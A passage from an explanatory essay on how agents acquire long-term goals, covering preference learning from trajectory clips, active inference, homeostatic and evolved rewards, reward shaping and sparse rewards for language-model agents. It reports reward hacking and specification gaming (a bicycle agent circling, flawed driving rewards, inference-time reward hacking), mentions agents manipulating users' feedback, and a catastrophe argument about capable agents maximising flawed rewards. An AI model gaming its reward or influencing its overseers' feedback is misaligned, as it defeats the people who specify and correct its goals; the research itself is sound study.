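These rewards add up to the final estimate minus the first, just as the rewards in Bowling and colleagues' construction add up to the utility of the final history, so any short-sightedness would come from the estimate rather than the formula. The Interactive Agents Team warned that raters may concentrate on moments that are easy to judge, and that the method gives every mark equal weight. This could produce "myopic agents" that avoid any action people often mark as a mistake, even when it is the only way to reach the goal.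 For instance, an agent might refuse to empty a cupboard even though it must do so to repair the shelf. Judging whole interactions would address this, but would provide much less feedback to learn from.

### Separating goals from expectations

A person who watches a clip of a chess game probably judges it partly by how they think the game will continue. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, compare three assumptions an agent could make about how people score such clips:

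- **Partial return** is the sum of the rewards within the clip. It ignores anything that might happen afterwards.
- **Cumulative advantage** measures how much worse each action was than the best available one, given what the person believes about the world.
- **Bootstrapped return** is the sum of the rewards within the clip plus *V*, the person's own estimate of the rewards that will follow its last moment.

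Their example is a robot looking for treasure on a grid. In a simple numerical version, the grid is a row of seven cells. The treasure is in cell 7 and is worth 10, and each step carries a penalty of 1. The robot starts in cell 2. Clip A shows it taking one step left, to cell 1, and clip B shows it taking two steps right, to cell 4.

| | Clip A: one step left | Clip B: two steps right |
|---|---|---|
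| Partial return | −1 | −2 |
| Bootstrapped return, if cell 1 is a dead end | −1 + 4 = 3 | −2 + 7 = 5 |
| Bootstrapped return, if the row wraps around | −1 + 9 = 8 | −2 + 7 = 5 |

Someone who knows that cell 1 is a dead end prefers B. Someone who wrongly believes that the row wraps around prefers A, because they think a step left from cell 1 leads to cell 7. Both want the robot to reach the treasure quickly.

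Suppose an agent learns from the second person, and knows that the row doesn't wrap around. If it assumes cumulative advantage, it takes the preference for A to mean that going left really is the best move. It can explain this only by inferring a large reward at the left end. The agent therefore mistakes the person's false belief about what happens next for a goal, and it goes to the left end and stays there.

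An agent that assumes bootstrapped return learns the reward and the person's expectations separately. It can attribute the appeal of cell 1 to those expectations, discard them, and plan with its own knowledge of the grid. Comparing clips that end in the same place helps separate the two, because the expectations cancel out and only the rewards within the clips affect which clip the person prefers. In chess, such an agent could learn that people like to see the queen captured because they expect it to lead to a win.

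Marklund and Van Roy work out when an agent with unlimited comparisons would recover the person's real goal:

| How the person actually chooses | Agent assumes partial return | Agent assumes cumulative advantage | Agent assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cumulative advantage, correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cumulative advantage, mistaken beliefs | No | No | No |
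| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

Bootstrapped return is the safest assumption of the three, but it fails along with the others in the third row.

They also ran a simulation with two artificial people who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a 5 × 5 grid. One of them wrongly believed that the robot could pass through the walls and come out on the other side. The agent recovered the same reward from both, but it needed about 15,000 comparisons of three-step clips, a lot for a grid of 25 cells, to bring its typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning was even slower when the simulated person's expectations about the future counted for more than the clip itself, as they usually do in a long task. Using clips with the same ending sped up learning, but such pairs are much harder to arrange outside a simulation.

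Their proof also assumes that the person expects the effects of any clip to fade in the long run, so it doesn't directly cover choices that people believe will make things permanently better or worse. Those may be the long-term preferences that matter most.

### When preferences change

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning represents the human's reward with fixed parameters. But someone who asks for help with a retirement plan at thirty may want a different life at sixty. Lambert notes that people's preferences change over time and may shift even while they label a long series of examples.

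A natural response to changing preferences is to keep collecting evidence and give less weight to old answers. The Interactive Agents Team tried a version of this on requests to build towers. They collected new judgements on the improved agent, updated the reward model and trained again. After the second round, the agent scored better than people. This approach keeps a reward model up to date, but it doesn't settle whether a thirty-year plan should follow the preferences someone had when they asked for it or the ones they develop later. It may also give a capable agent a reason to influence what people come to want, which is close to Byrnes's worry about agents that manipulate their users' feedback.

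### When the model of the person is wrong

All these methods rely on assumptions about how people make choices. Inverse reward design treats the designer's mistakes as random, so it may mislead an agent whose designer makes the same kind of mistake every time. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out that the standard way of solving the cooperative game is optimal only if the human always picks the best action.

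A robot may also misjudge which options a person had. In an example from *introduction to choice set misspecification in reward*, a person jumps on a table to clean the top racks, which the robot can't do. If the robot recognises this, it can fall back on a safe default; otherwise, it may draw the wrong conclusion about what the person wants.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* (2019) explores one reply, learning people's biases from data. This still needs some assumptions, since a strange choice could reflect either an unusual goal or an ordinary mistake. If a person never saves money, an agent can't tell from that alone whether they care little about old age or fail to act on what they care about. Designers who use this approach to avoid building structure into the reward by hand therefore still have to build some into the model of the person.

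A better model may not be enough for very capable agents. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study agents that maximise a fixed reward for outcomes. Their argument applies whether a programmer wrote the reward, a network learned it from comparisons, or developers derived it from a written constitution. They measure how many bits of information about the true objective the reward contains, and prove that, under certain conditions, a safe reward would need an impractically large number of bits.

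In this model, the danger comes from the agent's competence. A robot that acts on the output of an untrained network falls over and does no harm. A superintelligent robot that uses an untrained network as its reward function has an essentially arbitrary objective, and may rearrange the world to raise its score. In the model, limiting the agent's abilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces something useful. How far this applies to real systems depends on whether the real world meets the model's conditions.

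Uncertainty about the reward doesn't by itself prevent this result. An agent that maximises the average of its candidate rewards is still pursuing one fixed reward, as the robot that went into the lava was. To avoid this, the agent would have to use its uncertainty differently, such as by planning for the worst case or continuing to ask people what they want.

Current systems use simpler forms of caution. A language model can write many answers and return the one that a reward model scores highest, but if it chooses among too many, the top answer may score highest because of the reward model's errors. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) presents HedgeTune, an algorithm that calibrates how strongly to select for the score. This reduces the damage from a flawed reward but doesn't identify which situations the reward fails to cover.

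## The view that agents can form preferences without a reward

Inverse reward design, assistance games and reward models all assume that people have an objective and that the agent should infer it. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, and his collaborators start with the agent's own expectations. In their framework, active inference, an agent acts to bring about what it expects to observe, as a person who expects to be warm puts on a coat when the temperature falls. These expectations, or prior preferences, serve as goals. Active inference uses no reward, so if an agent can acquire prior preferences from its own experience, its long-term preferences don't have to be built into a reward.

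### Goals as expectations

A prior preference is a probability distribution over outcomes. An agent that assigns 90% to "warm" and 10% to "cold" prefers to be warm. A score on a screen is just another observation, which an agent may or may not prefer. In *Active inference*, Sajid and colleagues stress that value is therefore a property of the agent, not of its environment.

The agent also needs a generative model, which represents how hidden states of the world produce observations and how actions change those states. It uses this model to predict the results of each plan, meaning a sequence of actions, and favours plans with a low expected free energy:

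$$G(\pi) = \underbrace{D_{KL}\left[\,Q(o \mid \pi)\,\|\,P(o \mid C)\,\right]}_{\text{risk}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(s \mid \pi)}\left[\,H[P(o \mid s)]\,\right]}_{\text{ambiguity}}$$

Here *Q*(*o* | π) is what the agent predicts it will observe under plan π, and *P*(*o* | *C*) is what it prefers to observe. Risk measures how far apart these two distributions are, and is zero when they match. Ambiguity is high when the plan leads to states where the agent would learn little from its observations, such as a dark room.

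For the agent that prefers warmth, a plan certain to leave it warm has a risk of ln(1/0.9), or about 0.11. A plan equally likely to leave it warm or cold has a risk of 0.51, so the agent chooses the first plan.

An agent that matches a preferred distribution can behave differently from one that maximises reward. Suppose an agent prefers to drink tea on 70% of mornings and coffee on 30%. Drinking tea every morning has a risk of 0.36, while a 70/30 mixture has none. A reward-maximiser that liked tea better would always drink tea. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020) connect the two approaches in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* by making the preference for each state proportional to exp(β*R*), where *R* is the state's reward. If tea is worth 1 and coffee 0, then β = 1 gives tea 73% of the probability and β = 5 gives it 99.3%. As β grows, the agent's preference concentrates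 on the most rewarding states.

Even then, the standard algorithm is guaranteed to maximise reward only when it plans one step ahead. Over longer horizons, it scores fixed sequences of actions, including continuations the agent would never choose after seeing the result of its first step. Da Costa and colleagues prove that a recursive version, which counts only the best later choices, maximises reward over any finite horizon if the agent knows how its environment works. Active inference also has its own source of short-sightedness, because predictions about the distant future are less precise and so distant outcomes have less influence on which plan the agent picks.

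Expected free energy can also be written so that the agent adds the information it expects to gain from a plan to how strongly it prefers the expected outcomes, then picks the plan with the highest total. This makes curiosity part of the objective. If the agent's preferences are flat, meaning that it finds every outcome equally likely in advance, only the expected information gain distinguishes one plan from another.

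### A frozen lake with no rewards

Sajid and colleagues tested this on a frozen lake, a 3 × 3 grid with a Frisbee in one cell and a hole in another. The agent starts in a corner, and an episode ends when it reaches the Frisbee, falls into the hole or has made 15 moves. Reaching the Frisbee scores 100. They compared active inference with Q-learning and with a Bayesian reinforcement learner, which keeps track of its uncertainty about the environment. The average scores under three of their reward settings were:

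| Reward or equivalent preference | Q-learning | Bayesian learner | Active inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 39.94 | 44.00 |
| −100 for the hole only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 for the Frisbee only | 95.32 | 99.74 | 99.50 |

Without rewards, Q-learning had nothing to learn from and went in circles until time ran out. Active inference and the Bayesian learner kept exploring, and active inference reached the Frisbee in 44% of episodes. This isn't evidence that it preferred the Frisbee, since finding the hole gives just as much information. The Frisbee must then be in the other of two possible cells. The Bayesian learner did nearly as well, so exploring without reward isn't unique to active inference.

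Curiosity of this kind makes a poor lasting goal. Sajid and colleagues point out that once an agent with flat preferences has learned a stable environment, little uncertainty remains and the agent's behaviour loses its purpose.

The second row shows that a preference can also be too narrow. All three agents learned to avoid the hole, but nothing made them seek the Frisbee. The two agents that tracked their beliefs avoided both cells because either might contain the hole.

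### Preferences from repetition

In a further experiment, the agent learned its preferences. It kept a count for each outcome, starting at 1, and added to it whenever the outcome occurred. The agent's preference for an outcome was that outcome's share of the total count.

A simplified version counts only whether each episode ends in the hole, at the Frisbee or still on the ice.

| Episodes so far | Counts (hole, Frisbee, ice) | Preference for the hole | Preference for the Frisbee |
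|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1, 1 | 33% | 33% |
| One fall | 2, 1, 1 | 50% | 25% |
| Five falls | 6, 1, 1 | 75% | 12.5% |
| Twenty falls | 21, 1, 1 | 91% | 4% |

The agent chooses plans that match its preferences, so each fall into the hole makes another more likely and the habit harder to break. After one fall, a single visit to the Frisbee would lower the preference for the hole from 50% to 40%. After twenty falls, the same visit would lower it only from 91% to 87.5%.

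Some of the agents fell into the hole early on and came to prefer it, while others happened to find the Frisbee and came to prefer that. An agent that learned about the lake and its own preferences at the same time explored at first, but after five trials it went straight to the hole. Sajid and colleagues imagine this agent concluding, "I am the sort of creature that enjoys spending time in holes".

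### Stable and changing worlds

*Active inference* used a tiny grid and a hand-written model. Pepper, the method in *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning*, applies the same counting rule to agents that learn their model with a neural network. After training the model, Sajid and colleagues froze its weights and let only the preferences change, so any change in behaviour had to come from the preferences.

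They used a larger frozen lake and varied how often the map changed. To measure exploration, they compared an agent's paths in different episodes, taking the largest distance from a point on one path to the nearest point on another. Agents that repeat the same path score close to zero.

- When the map never changed, agents became confident in their preferences and kept to a small part of the lake.
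- When it changed every 20 steps, they explored most and tended to take long paths.
- When it changed at every step, they went back to satisfying their preferences. They had settled on two kinds of state and moved directly to one of them, whatever the map looked like.

The last result is encouraging for anyone who wants an agent to keep its aims in a noisy environment, but those aims could be strange. In a three-dimensional room with red and green floor tiles, agents came to prefer looking at the grey walls, and those that started beside a wall stayed there. Walls filled much of what the agents saw, so the counts for walls rose quickly.

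The persistence of these preferences also depends on the agent's accumulated counts, a stored record of its experience that a designer can keep or erase. In an additional experiment, agents explored consistently when their counts were removed.

An agent can therefore form a lasting preference without a reward. But the counting rule strengthens the agent's preference for whatever it encounters often, whether or not the designer wants that. The Pepper paper acknowledges that removing the reward removes the designer's only clear channel for controlling the agent, and it advises against using Pepper where people need that control, as in self-driving cars.

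### The reply that this is a different problem

Supporters of active inference dispute that hole-seeking is a failure. Sajid and colleagues agree that an agent shouldn't develop ulterior motives if the problem is to maximise a reward somebody has specified. But active inference addresses how a creature maintains a consistent way of life and persists over time. An agent that reliably returns to its hole has succeeded by that standard.

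This position is coherent, and it suits the study of animals better than the design of tools. But the frozen lake simulation doesn't test persistence very well, because an agent that falls into the hole starts a new episode unharmed. On a real lake, a creature that learned to like holes in the ice would soon die. Familiar outcomes are safe only if unsafe ones tend to kill the creature before it gets used to them, which doesn't happen in the simulation.

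### Who designs the preferences?

In most applications of active inference, the designer sets the agent's preferences rather than letting the agent learn them. *Prior Preference Learning from Experts* (Shin, Kim and Hwang, 2021) says that how to set them is the same question as how to design a reward.

Their example is the mountain car, a standard test in which a car with a weak engine must first back away from the goal to gain enough momentum to climb a hill. A common way to specify the agent's preference is a bell curve centred on the goal. With a standard deviation of 1, moving from one unit to two units from the goal lowers the log-preference by 1.5, so the preference penalises the move the car needs to make. An agent that planned far enough ahead could accept this loss, but in their experiments a fixed preference of this kind produced little learning on the mountain car.

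Shin and colleagues instead learned the preference from an expert's behaviour. The agent prefers whatever the expert would probably have observed next from the current observation, which may mean rolling backwards. They trained this preference on 5,000 pairs of successive observations, and the agent performed much better. They also show that the log-preference plus the information term can serve as an ordinary one-step reward, which three standard reinforcement learning algorithms used to learn to balance a pole. The information term made no significant difference in these tasks, so most of the useful guidance came from the expert.

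In *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri compared "hard" goals, which put nearly all the probability on one cell of a 3 × 3 grid, with "soft" goals, which spread it according to distance from the target. They also tried giving the agent a different intermediate goal for each step. All agents with hard intermediate goals succeeded from the eighth episode onwards. Without intermediate goals, at least 60% succeeded in most episodes, but this share dropped sharply around episode 50.

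The arithmetic of risk helps explain the difference. Suppose the agent assigns 92% to the final cell and 1% to each of the other eight, and compares two four-step plans. One follows a route that it knows reaches the goal on the last step. It has never tried the other, so it thinks it could end up in any cell at each step. The total risks are:

| Plan | Final goal at every step | Intermediate goal at each step |
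|---|---|---|
| Known route to the goal | 13.9 | 0.3 |
| Untried plan | 7.6 | 7.6 |

When the agent has only the final goal, the known route looks worse because the agent is sure it will spend three steps in cells it doesn't prefer. The untried plan leaves open the possibility of being at the goal. Torresan and colleagues found that agents without intermediate goals rated some failing plans above successful ones for this reason. Many still reached the goal because they chose each action by adding up the support for it across all the plans.

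Intermediate goals solve the problem, but somebody has to supply the route. Agents given these goals also learned less about the rest of the grid. Agents without them eventually discovered all six routes to the goal, and Torresan and colleagues suggest that this might help if one route became blocked, though they didn't test this.

Someone also has to design the generative model. On the frozen lake, the experimenters sometimes swapped the Frisbee and the hole. The active inference agent recovered after one episode, whereas the reinforcement learners took around 40 after the first swap. But the experimenters had built both possible layouts into the agent's model, so it only had to work out which one applied. They acknowledge that a Bayesian learner might do as well if more work went into its design, and that defining a suitable model for a complex task could be hard. Pepper learns its model,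 but according to the technical appendix, that training used an intrinsic reward for visiting places where the predictions of several networks differed.

Active inference therefore gives only limited help to someone who wants a useful agent with long-term goals. If the designer specifies the preferences, those preferences act as a reward and are just as easy to get wrong. If the agent learns them by counting, they don't depend on a reward, but the designer has little control over them.

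### Curiosity and self-chosen goals

Other researchers still use reinforcement learning but have the agent produce its own reward. Barto, Singh and Lewis trace this work on "intrinsic motivation" to the early 1990s, when Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced methods that imitated curiosity. Engineers often add a curiosity bonus to help an agent find a sparse reward, but an agent can also learn with curiosity as its only reward. Someone still has to write the rule that measures novelty or learning, but that rule can be the same for every task, so it contains no hand-made stages for particular tasks.

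Curiosity drives an agent to keep learning but doesn't give it a particular goal. *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues, 2021) describes autotelic agents, which also represent possible goals, choose among them and use their own learning signals to master them. Like a child at play, such an agent might discover that blocks can stack and then decide to build a tower. By choosing goals that are neither too easy nor too hard, it can create a sequence of increasingly difficult tasks that nobody planned.

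Sigaud and colleagues recognise the same conflict between autonomy and usefulness that appears in Pepper. They write that an agent that decided everything for itself, with no regard for people's needs, would be useless and perhaps dangerous. As a remedy, they propose a tutor who would influence which goals the agent can represent and which it tends to choose, without dictating each one, as an adult might guide a child's play. They compared existing systems with children's abilities and found that the systems set their own goals but had only some of the social abilities that teaching relies on. The proposal is a research plan, and it leaves open whether an agent would keep a taught goal after the tutor left.

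### Rewards that come from needs

Homeostatic reinforcement learning ties an agent's preferences to staying alive, which the frozen-lake experiment failed to do. The idea goes back to the psychologist Clark Hull, who proposed in 1943 that animals act to reduce drives such as hunger. A drive *D* measures how far the body is from a set point, such as a healthy level of energy or a normal temperature. The reward, as *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) defines it, is proportional to the fall in the drive:

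$$r_{t+1} = \beta\,(D_t - D_{t+1})$$

Suppose β = 1, the energy set point is 10, and a meal adds 3. An animal at 4 moves to 7, which cuts its drive from 6 to 3 and gives a reward of 3. An animal at 9 moves to 12, which raises its drive from 1 to 2 and gives a reward of −1. The same meal is good or bad depending on the animal's energy level, so no fixed reward for eating could produce this behaviour.

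Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, prove that seeking such rewards amounts to keeping the body stable. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021) states the result in terms of discounting: maximising discounted rewards is equivalent to minimising discounted drives. The reason is visible when the rewards are added up with β = 1:

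$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t (D_t - D_{t+1}) = D_0 - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{t-1} D_t$$

The starting drive *D*₀ is fixed, so an animal can increase the total only by keeping later drives low. This depends on discounting. If γ were 1 in a task with a definite end, the total would be the first drive minus the last, so going hungry earlier would not lower the total as long as the animal ate at the end.

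A simple reward can therefore support a lifelong preference for staying well, without a separate bonus for finding a berry bush or storing food for winter. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* also considers agents that get worse at looking after themselves as their condition declines. Such an agent has a reason to act before a small problem grows. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that combining homeostasis with reinforcement learning explains how animals learn complex survival strategies, and proposes the same combination for autonomous robots.

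An animal's set points aren't arbitrary, because an animal whose body aimed for the wrong temperature would die. A robot's designer can choose sensible set points for its battery and motors, but these would give the robot a lasting preference for maintaining itself, and people usually want it to do something else. A designer who adds a set point for "kitchen clean" is again writing a reward for the task.

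### Evolution in the designer's place

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, treat evolution as the designer of animals' needs and pleasures. Their account has the same structure as Sorg's optimal reward problem, with fitness, or reproductive success, in place of the designer's reward. A young predator might enjoy play that brings no food, because playing will make it a better hunter a year later.

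Singh and colleagues found that, even in simple problems, many reward functions led to better results than the obvious one for the task. This partly supports the claim that long-term preferences need structure in the reward, because selection can favour rewards for activities whose benefits come much later. But the structure doesn't have to come from a person who knows why those activities help.

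Singh and colleagues' framework compares candidate rewards by a fitness score. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) describes a simulation without such a score. Agents inherit their parents' reward functions with small mutations and learn to maximise them during their lives. They die of hunger or old age, and reward functions spread when the agents that have them live long enough to reproduce.

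*Artificial Id* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes an experiment without any reward. Shkolnikov put a simulated body in a dish with a source of food, and small controllers took turns steering it. The controllers that could sense food had only 20 adjustable numbers. Each controller had a limited lifetime, which ran down twenty times more slowly near the food. When one expired, a mutated copy of a randomly chosen living controller replaced it. The controllers couldn't observe how long they had left.

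In the version where local sensing mattered, the controllers evolved to follow the food signal. They kept the body near the food for 68%, 74% and 86% of the time in three runs, compared with 40.5% for the best constant push that used no sensors. Shkolnikov then swapped the signal's left and right. Controllers that could no longer evolve spent less than 1% of the time near the food, while populations that kept evolving developed a new way to reach it. The aim of staying near food persisted in the population after the old behaviour stopped working, but no individual controller adapted to the change. Three runs in one simulated dish also don't show how well the method would work for larger agents.

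In an earlier version of the dish, a rough guidance system already pushed the body towards the food, and selection produced a constant backward push that held it just inside the feeding area. This used no sensing, although a hand-written controller that used its sensors performed better. Shkolnikov acknowledges that persistence still acts as a fitness criterion for the population. Shkolnikov chose the rule that food prolongs a controller's life, and it led to an unintended shortcut, much as a badly written reward can.

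## Can long tasks be learned without hand-made intermediate rewards?

An agent may learn nothing from a reward that comes only at the end of a long task, as with the lock that needs twenty correct choices in a row. Engineers have usually added rewards for the stages in between. Whether an agent needs these extra rewards depends heavily on what it can already do when training starts.

### How rarely chance finds a distant reward

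Suppose a robot has six possible actions and must choose the right one ten times in a row to earn a reward of 1. If it acts at random, it succeeds about once in 60 million (6<sup>10</sup>) attempts. At one attempt a second, the first success would take nearly two years on average. If every correct action earned its own reward, the robot could find each one in about six tries, and all ten in about 60.

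Some initial skill also changes the odds enormously:

| Chance of the right action at each step | Success over 10 steps | Success over 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| One in six (random) | 1 in 60 million | 1 in 8 × 10<sup>38</sup> |
| 50% | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 10<sup>15</sup> |
| 90% | 1 in 3 | 1 in 194 |
| 99% | 9 in 10 | 6 in 10 |

Real tasks are usually more forgiving, since an agent can often undo a mistake or succeed by another route. But the table shows that a designer can make a distant reward reachable either by adding rewards along the way or by starting with an agent that already does most things right.

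Even an agent that sometimes succeeds has to work out which of its actions led to the success, a problem called credit assignment. *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"; Randløv, 1998) gives the example of a learner that turns the handlebars one way, then the other, then back again, and falls over. The penalty comes after the last turn, although an earlier one may have caused the fall. One remedy is to keep a fading record of recent choices and divide each reward or penalty among them, with the largest share going to the most recent.

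The agent learned to balance a simulated bicycle using only a penalty for falling. In one run, none of its first 151 rides was longer than 7 metres. On average, it could balance for 1,000 seconds after about 500 falls. The penalty was a sparse signal, but a bad rider soon falls, so every early attempt produced a penalty to learn from.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

Reaching a distant target is harder, because a bad rider almost never gets there. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), the agent had to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm added a reward for riding towards the goal but no penalty for riding away from it. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it collected the reward on the half of each circle that led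 towards the goal and lost nothing on the other half.

Randløv and Alstrøm recognised that their reward had encouraged the agent to circle. It was scoring well on the reward as written, so better training would only have made it circle more reliably.

### A bonus that leaves the goal alone

In 1999, three researchers worked out which bonuses are safe. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, have the designer assign a number Φ(*s*), called a potential, to every state *s*. When the agent moves from state *s* to state *s′*, it receives the task's reward plus

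$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Their theorem is that adding this bonus never changes which policies are best. The reason becomes clear when one adds up the discounted bonuses over an episode of *N* steps:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t \left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^N\,\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The intermediate potentials cancel in the sum, so if the potential is zero where the episode ends, the bonuses add up to −Φ(*s*₀) whatever the agent did. Every policy's return from a given start state shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

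A loop of three states shows how a potential-based bonus differs from the bicycle's bonus. An agent starts at A and can move to B and then to C. From C, it can go to the goal, which ends the episode, or back to A. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal adds 10, and rewards are not discounted. The simple bonus, like the bicycle's, gives 3 for every step towards the goal. The potential-based bonus uses a potential of −9 at A, −6 at B, −3 at C and 0 at the goal.

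| Move | Task reward | Simple progress bonus | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | −1 | 3 | 3 |
| B to C | −1 | 3 | 3 |
| C to the goal | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| C back to A | −1 | 0 | −6 |
| **One lap, A to A** | −3 | 6 | 0 |
| **Direct route from A to the goal** | 7 | 9 | 9 |

With the simple bonus, a lap earns −3 + 6 = 3. The direct route earns 16, so six laps beat it, and the best policy never leaves the loop. The potential-based bonus adds the same reward on the way to the goal but subtracts it all when the agent returns to A. The bonuses over a lap therefore sum to zero, and the lap earns −3, as it would without a bonus.

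Ng and colleagues also proved that, if the designer doesn't know how the environment works, no other kind of bonus based on single steps comes with this guarantee.

The theorem is relevant to the claim about long-term preferences because a potential-based bonus does not change which policy is best, however much hand-made structure it contains. The structure in such a bonus can only help an agent find that policy.

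How much potential-based shaping helps depends on the potential. Klassen notes in his lecture slides on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), that learning would be easy if each state's potential equalled its value under the best policy, because the agent could then choose well by looking one step ahead. A designer who knew those values would already have solved the task, but a rough estimate may be enough. Ng and colleagues tested a grid where each move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise went in a random direction. They estimated a cell's value as minus its distance from the goal, divided by 0.8, so a cell 16 steps away had a potential of −20. In another grid, the agent had to collect four flags in order before going to the goal, and the potential rose with each flag. Both potentials sped up learning.

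The guarantee concerns which policy is best, so an agent that stops learning early may still end up with a different one. A misleading potential can also slow learning. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, adds that the classical guarantee covers a potential that stays fixed, while many current systems revise their bonuses during training.

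### What engineers built in by hand

OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019, is a good example of how much of the reward engineers once designed by hand. A match lasts about 45 minutes, and each of the five players makes about 20,000 decisions. The engineers rewarded winning, but they also chose weights for gold, experience, health, deaths and destroyed towers. OpenAI also reported raising the discount factor during training, from 0.998 to 0.9997. At the speed the agents played, this meant that a reward counted for half as much when it was about five minutes away, rather than 46 seconds.

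OpenAI tested how much the hand-made rewards mattered in a smaller, one-against-one version of the game. An agent rewarded only for winning or losing learned about ten times more slowly and stalled for a while midway through training. It still reached the level of a semi-professional player, though not that of OpenAI's best one-against-one agent. Playing against copies of itself probably helped, because one side wins even when both play badly.

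In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player earns no points until reaching the first key, which requires climbing down ladders, jumping across a rope and avoiding a skull. DeepMind's DQN, which in 2015 matched or beat a professional games tester at many Atari games, scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge. In 2016, a DeepMind team gave an agent a bonus for finding screens unlike those it had seen before. It explored 15 rooms, while the same algorithm without the bonus explored two.

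OpenAI's random network distillation (2018) went further. A neural network with fixed, random weights converts each screen into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict that list. The prediction error is larger on unfamiliar screens, and the agent receives this error as a bonus. The agent averaged about 8,000 points, more than the average human player, and occasionally finished the first level.

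These bonuses contain nothing about keys or ladders, so they are strong evidence that an agent doesn't need rewards for each stage of a task. But agents rewarded for failing to predict what comes next got stuck in a maze that contained a television showing random pictures, because the pictures never became predictable. Most curiosity bonuses also lack the form that Ng and colleagues require, so they can change which policy is best. Engineers can shrink the bonus during training, but then it helps less.

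Autonomous driving shows what happens when designers rely on shaping. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues developed eight simple checks for reward functions, applied them to published work and found flaws almost everywhere. One check compares the penalty for a crash with the reward for driving. Suppose a completed trip earns 10 points, a crash subtracts 100 and staying parked earns 0. A car that crashes on one trip in twelve earns 110 − 100 = 10 points over twelve trips, so it scores higher than a car that never leaves the garage, though few people would prefer it. The designer may never notice the problem, because each number looks reasonable on its own.

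Hand-made intermediate rewards remain common. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) gives its agents small rewards at every time step for staying near the centre of the road and pointing along it. Following an earlier system called Gigaflow, the researchers draw most of the reward weights at random and give them to the agent as inputs, so it learns to drive under many versions of the reward. They left out any penalty for crossing a stop line because they wanted cars to stop there only to give way. Gigaflow's published description is inconsistent on this point, so they couldn't be sure whether their choice matched it.

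### The diamonds and the twelve milestones

A well-known result from Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and build tools, suggests that agents can learn long tasks without hand-made guidance. DreamerV3 (Hafner et al., 2023) was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the game from scratch, without human demonstrations. An episode can last 36,000 steps, or half an hour of play. DreamerV3 learns a model of how the game responds to its actions and practises inside that model.

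DreamerV3 was rewarded for intermediate items as well as for diamonds. In each episode, it received a reward of 1 the first time it obtained each of twelve items: a log, a plank, a stick, a crafting table, a wooden pickaxe, cobblestone, a stone pickaxe, iron ore, a furnace, an iron ingot, an iron pickaxe and a diamond. It also received tiny rewards for gaining health and tiny penalties for losing it. The researchers also made blocks easier to break.

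Because each item counted only once, the agent couldn't earn more by collecting logs over and over, as the bicycle agent did by riding in circles. But someone who knew the game had chosen the list of items. An agent that reached the iron pickaxe and never looked for a diamond would still get 11 of the 12 possible points. DreamerV3 shows that an agent can cover the long stretches between milestones without help, but it's still unclear whether the agent could have succeeded without rewards for the milestones.

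### Starting from a pretrained model

Language models start reinforcement learning in the conditions described in the lower rows of the first table. Their training text includes descriptions of most tasks that people set them. They often get individual steps right before receiving any reward, so a single check at the end of the task may be enough.

The most direct test so far comes from Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*. They used TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which an agent receives a request for a trip, searches for flights, restaurants and places to stay, and writes an itinerary. A plan succeeds only if it passes every check, both the user's requirements, such as a budget, and common-sense rules, such as not inventing a hotel. They compared four rewards:

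- The dense reward adds up all the partial scores, including the share of checks passed in each category.
- The semi-sparse reward gives credit for passing every check in a category, and for overall success.
- The success-only reward is 1 for a plan that passes everything and 0 otherwise.
- The staged reward starts out dense and becomes success-only during training.

The models had 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters (adjustable weights). Their success rates on 1,000 test requests were:

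| | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 6.9% | 12.2% | 19.7% |
| Dense | 33.1% | 47.0% | **62.8%** |
| Semi-sparse | 30.1% | 48.2% | 58.9% |
| Success-only | 33.8% | 46.6% | 60.9% |
| Staged | **34.9%** | **49.9%** | 57.0% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that feedback on the outcome alone is insufficient, since the success-only reward never came first. Their results support a milder conclusion, because the success-only reward trailed the best reward by only 1.1, 3.3 and 1.9 points at the three model sizes, and sampling error alone is about 1.5 points for each figure. With the success-only reward, moving from the smallest model to the largest added 27 points. For the smallest model, changing the training algorithm also mattered more than changing the reward. With the semi-sparse reward, a method that explored more widely raised that model's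 success rate from 30.1% to 37.5%.

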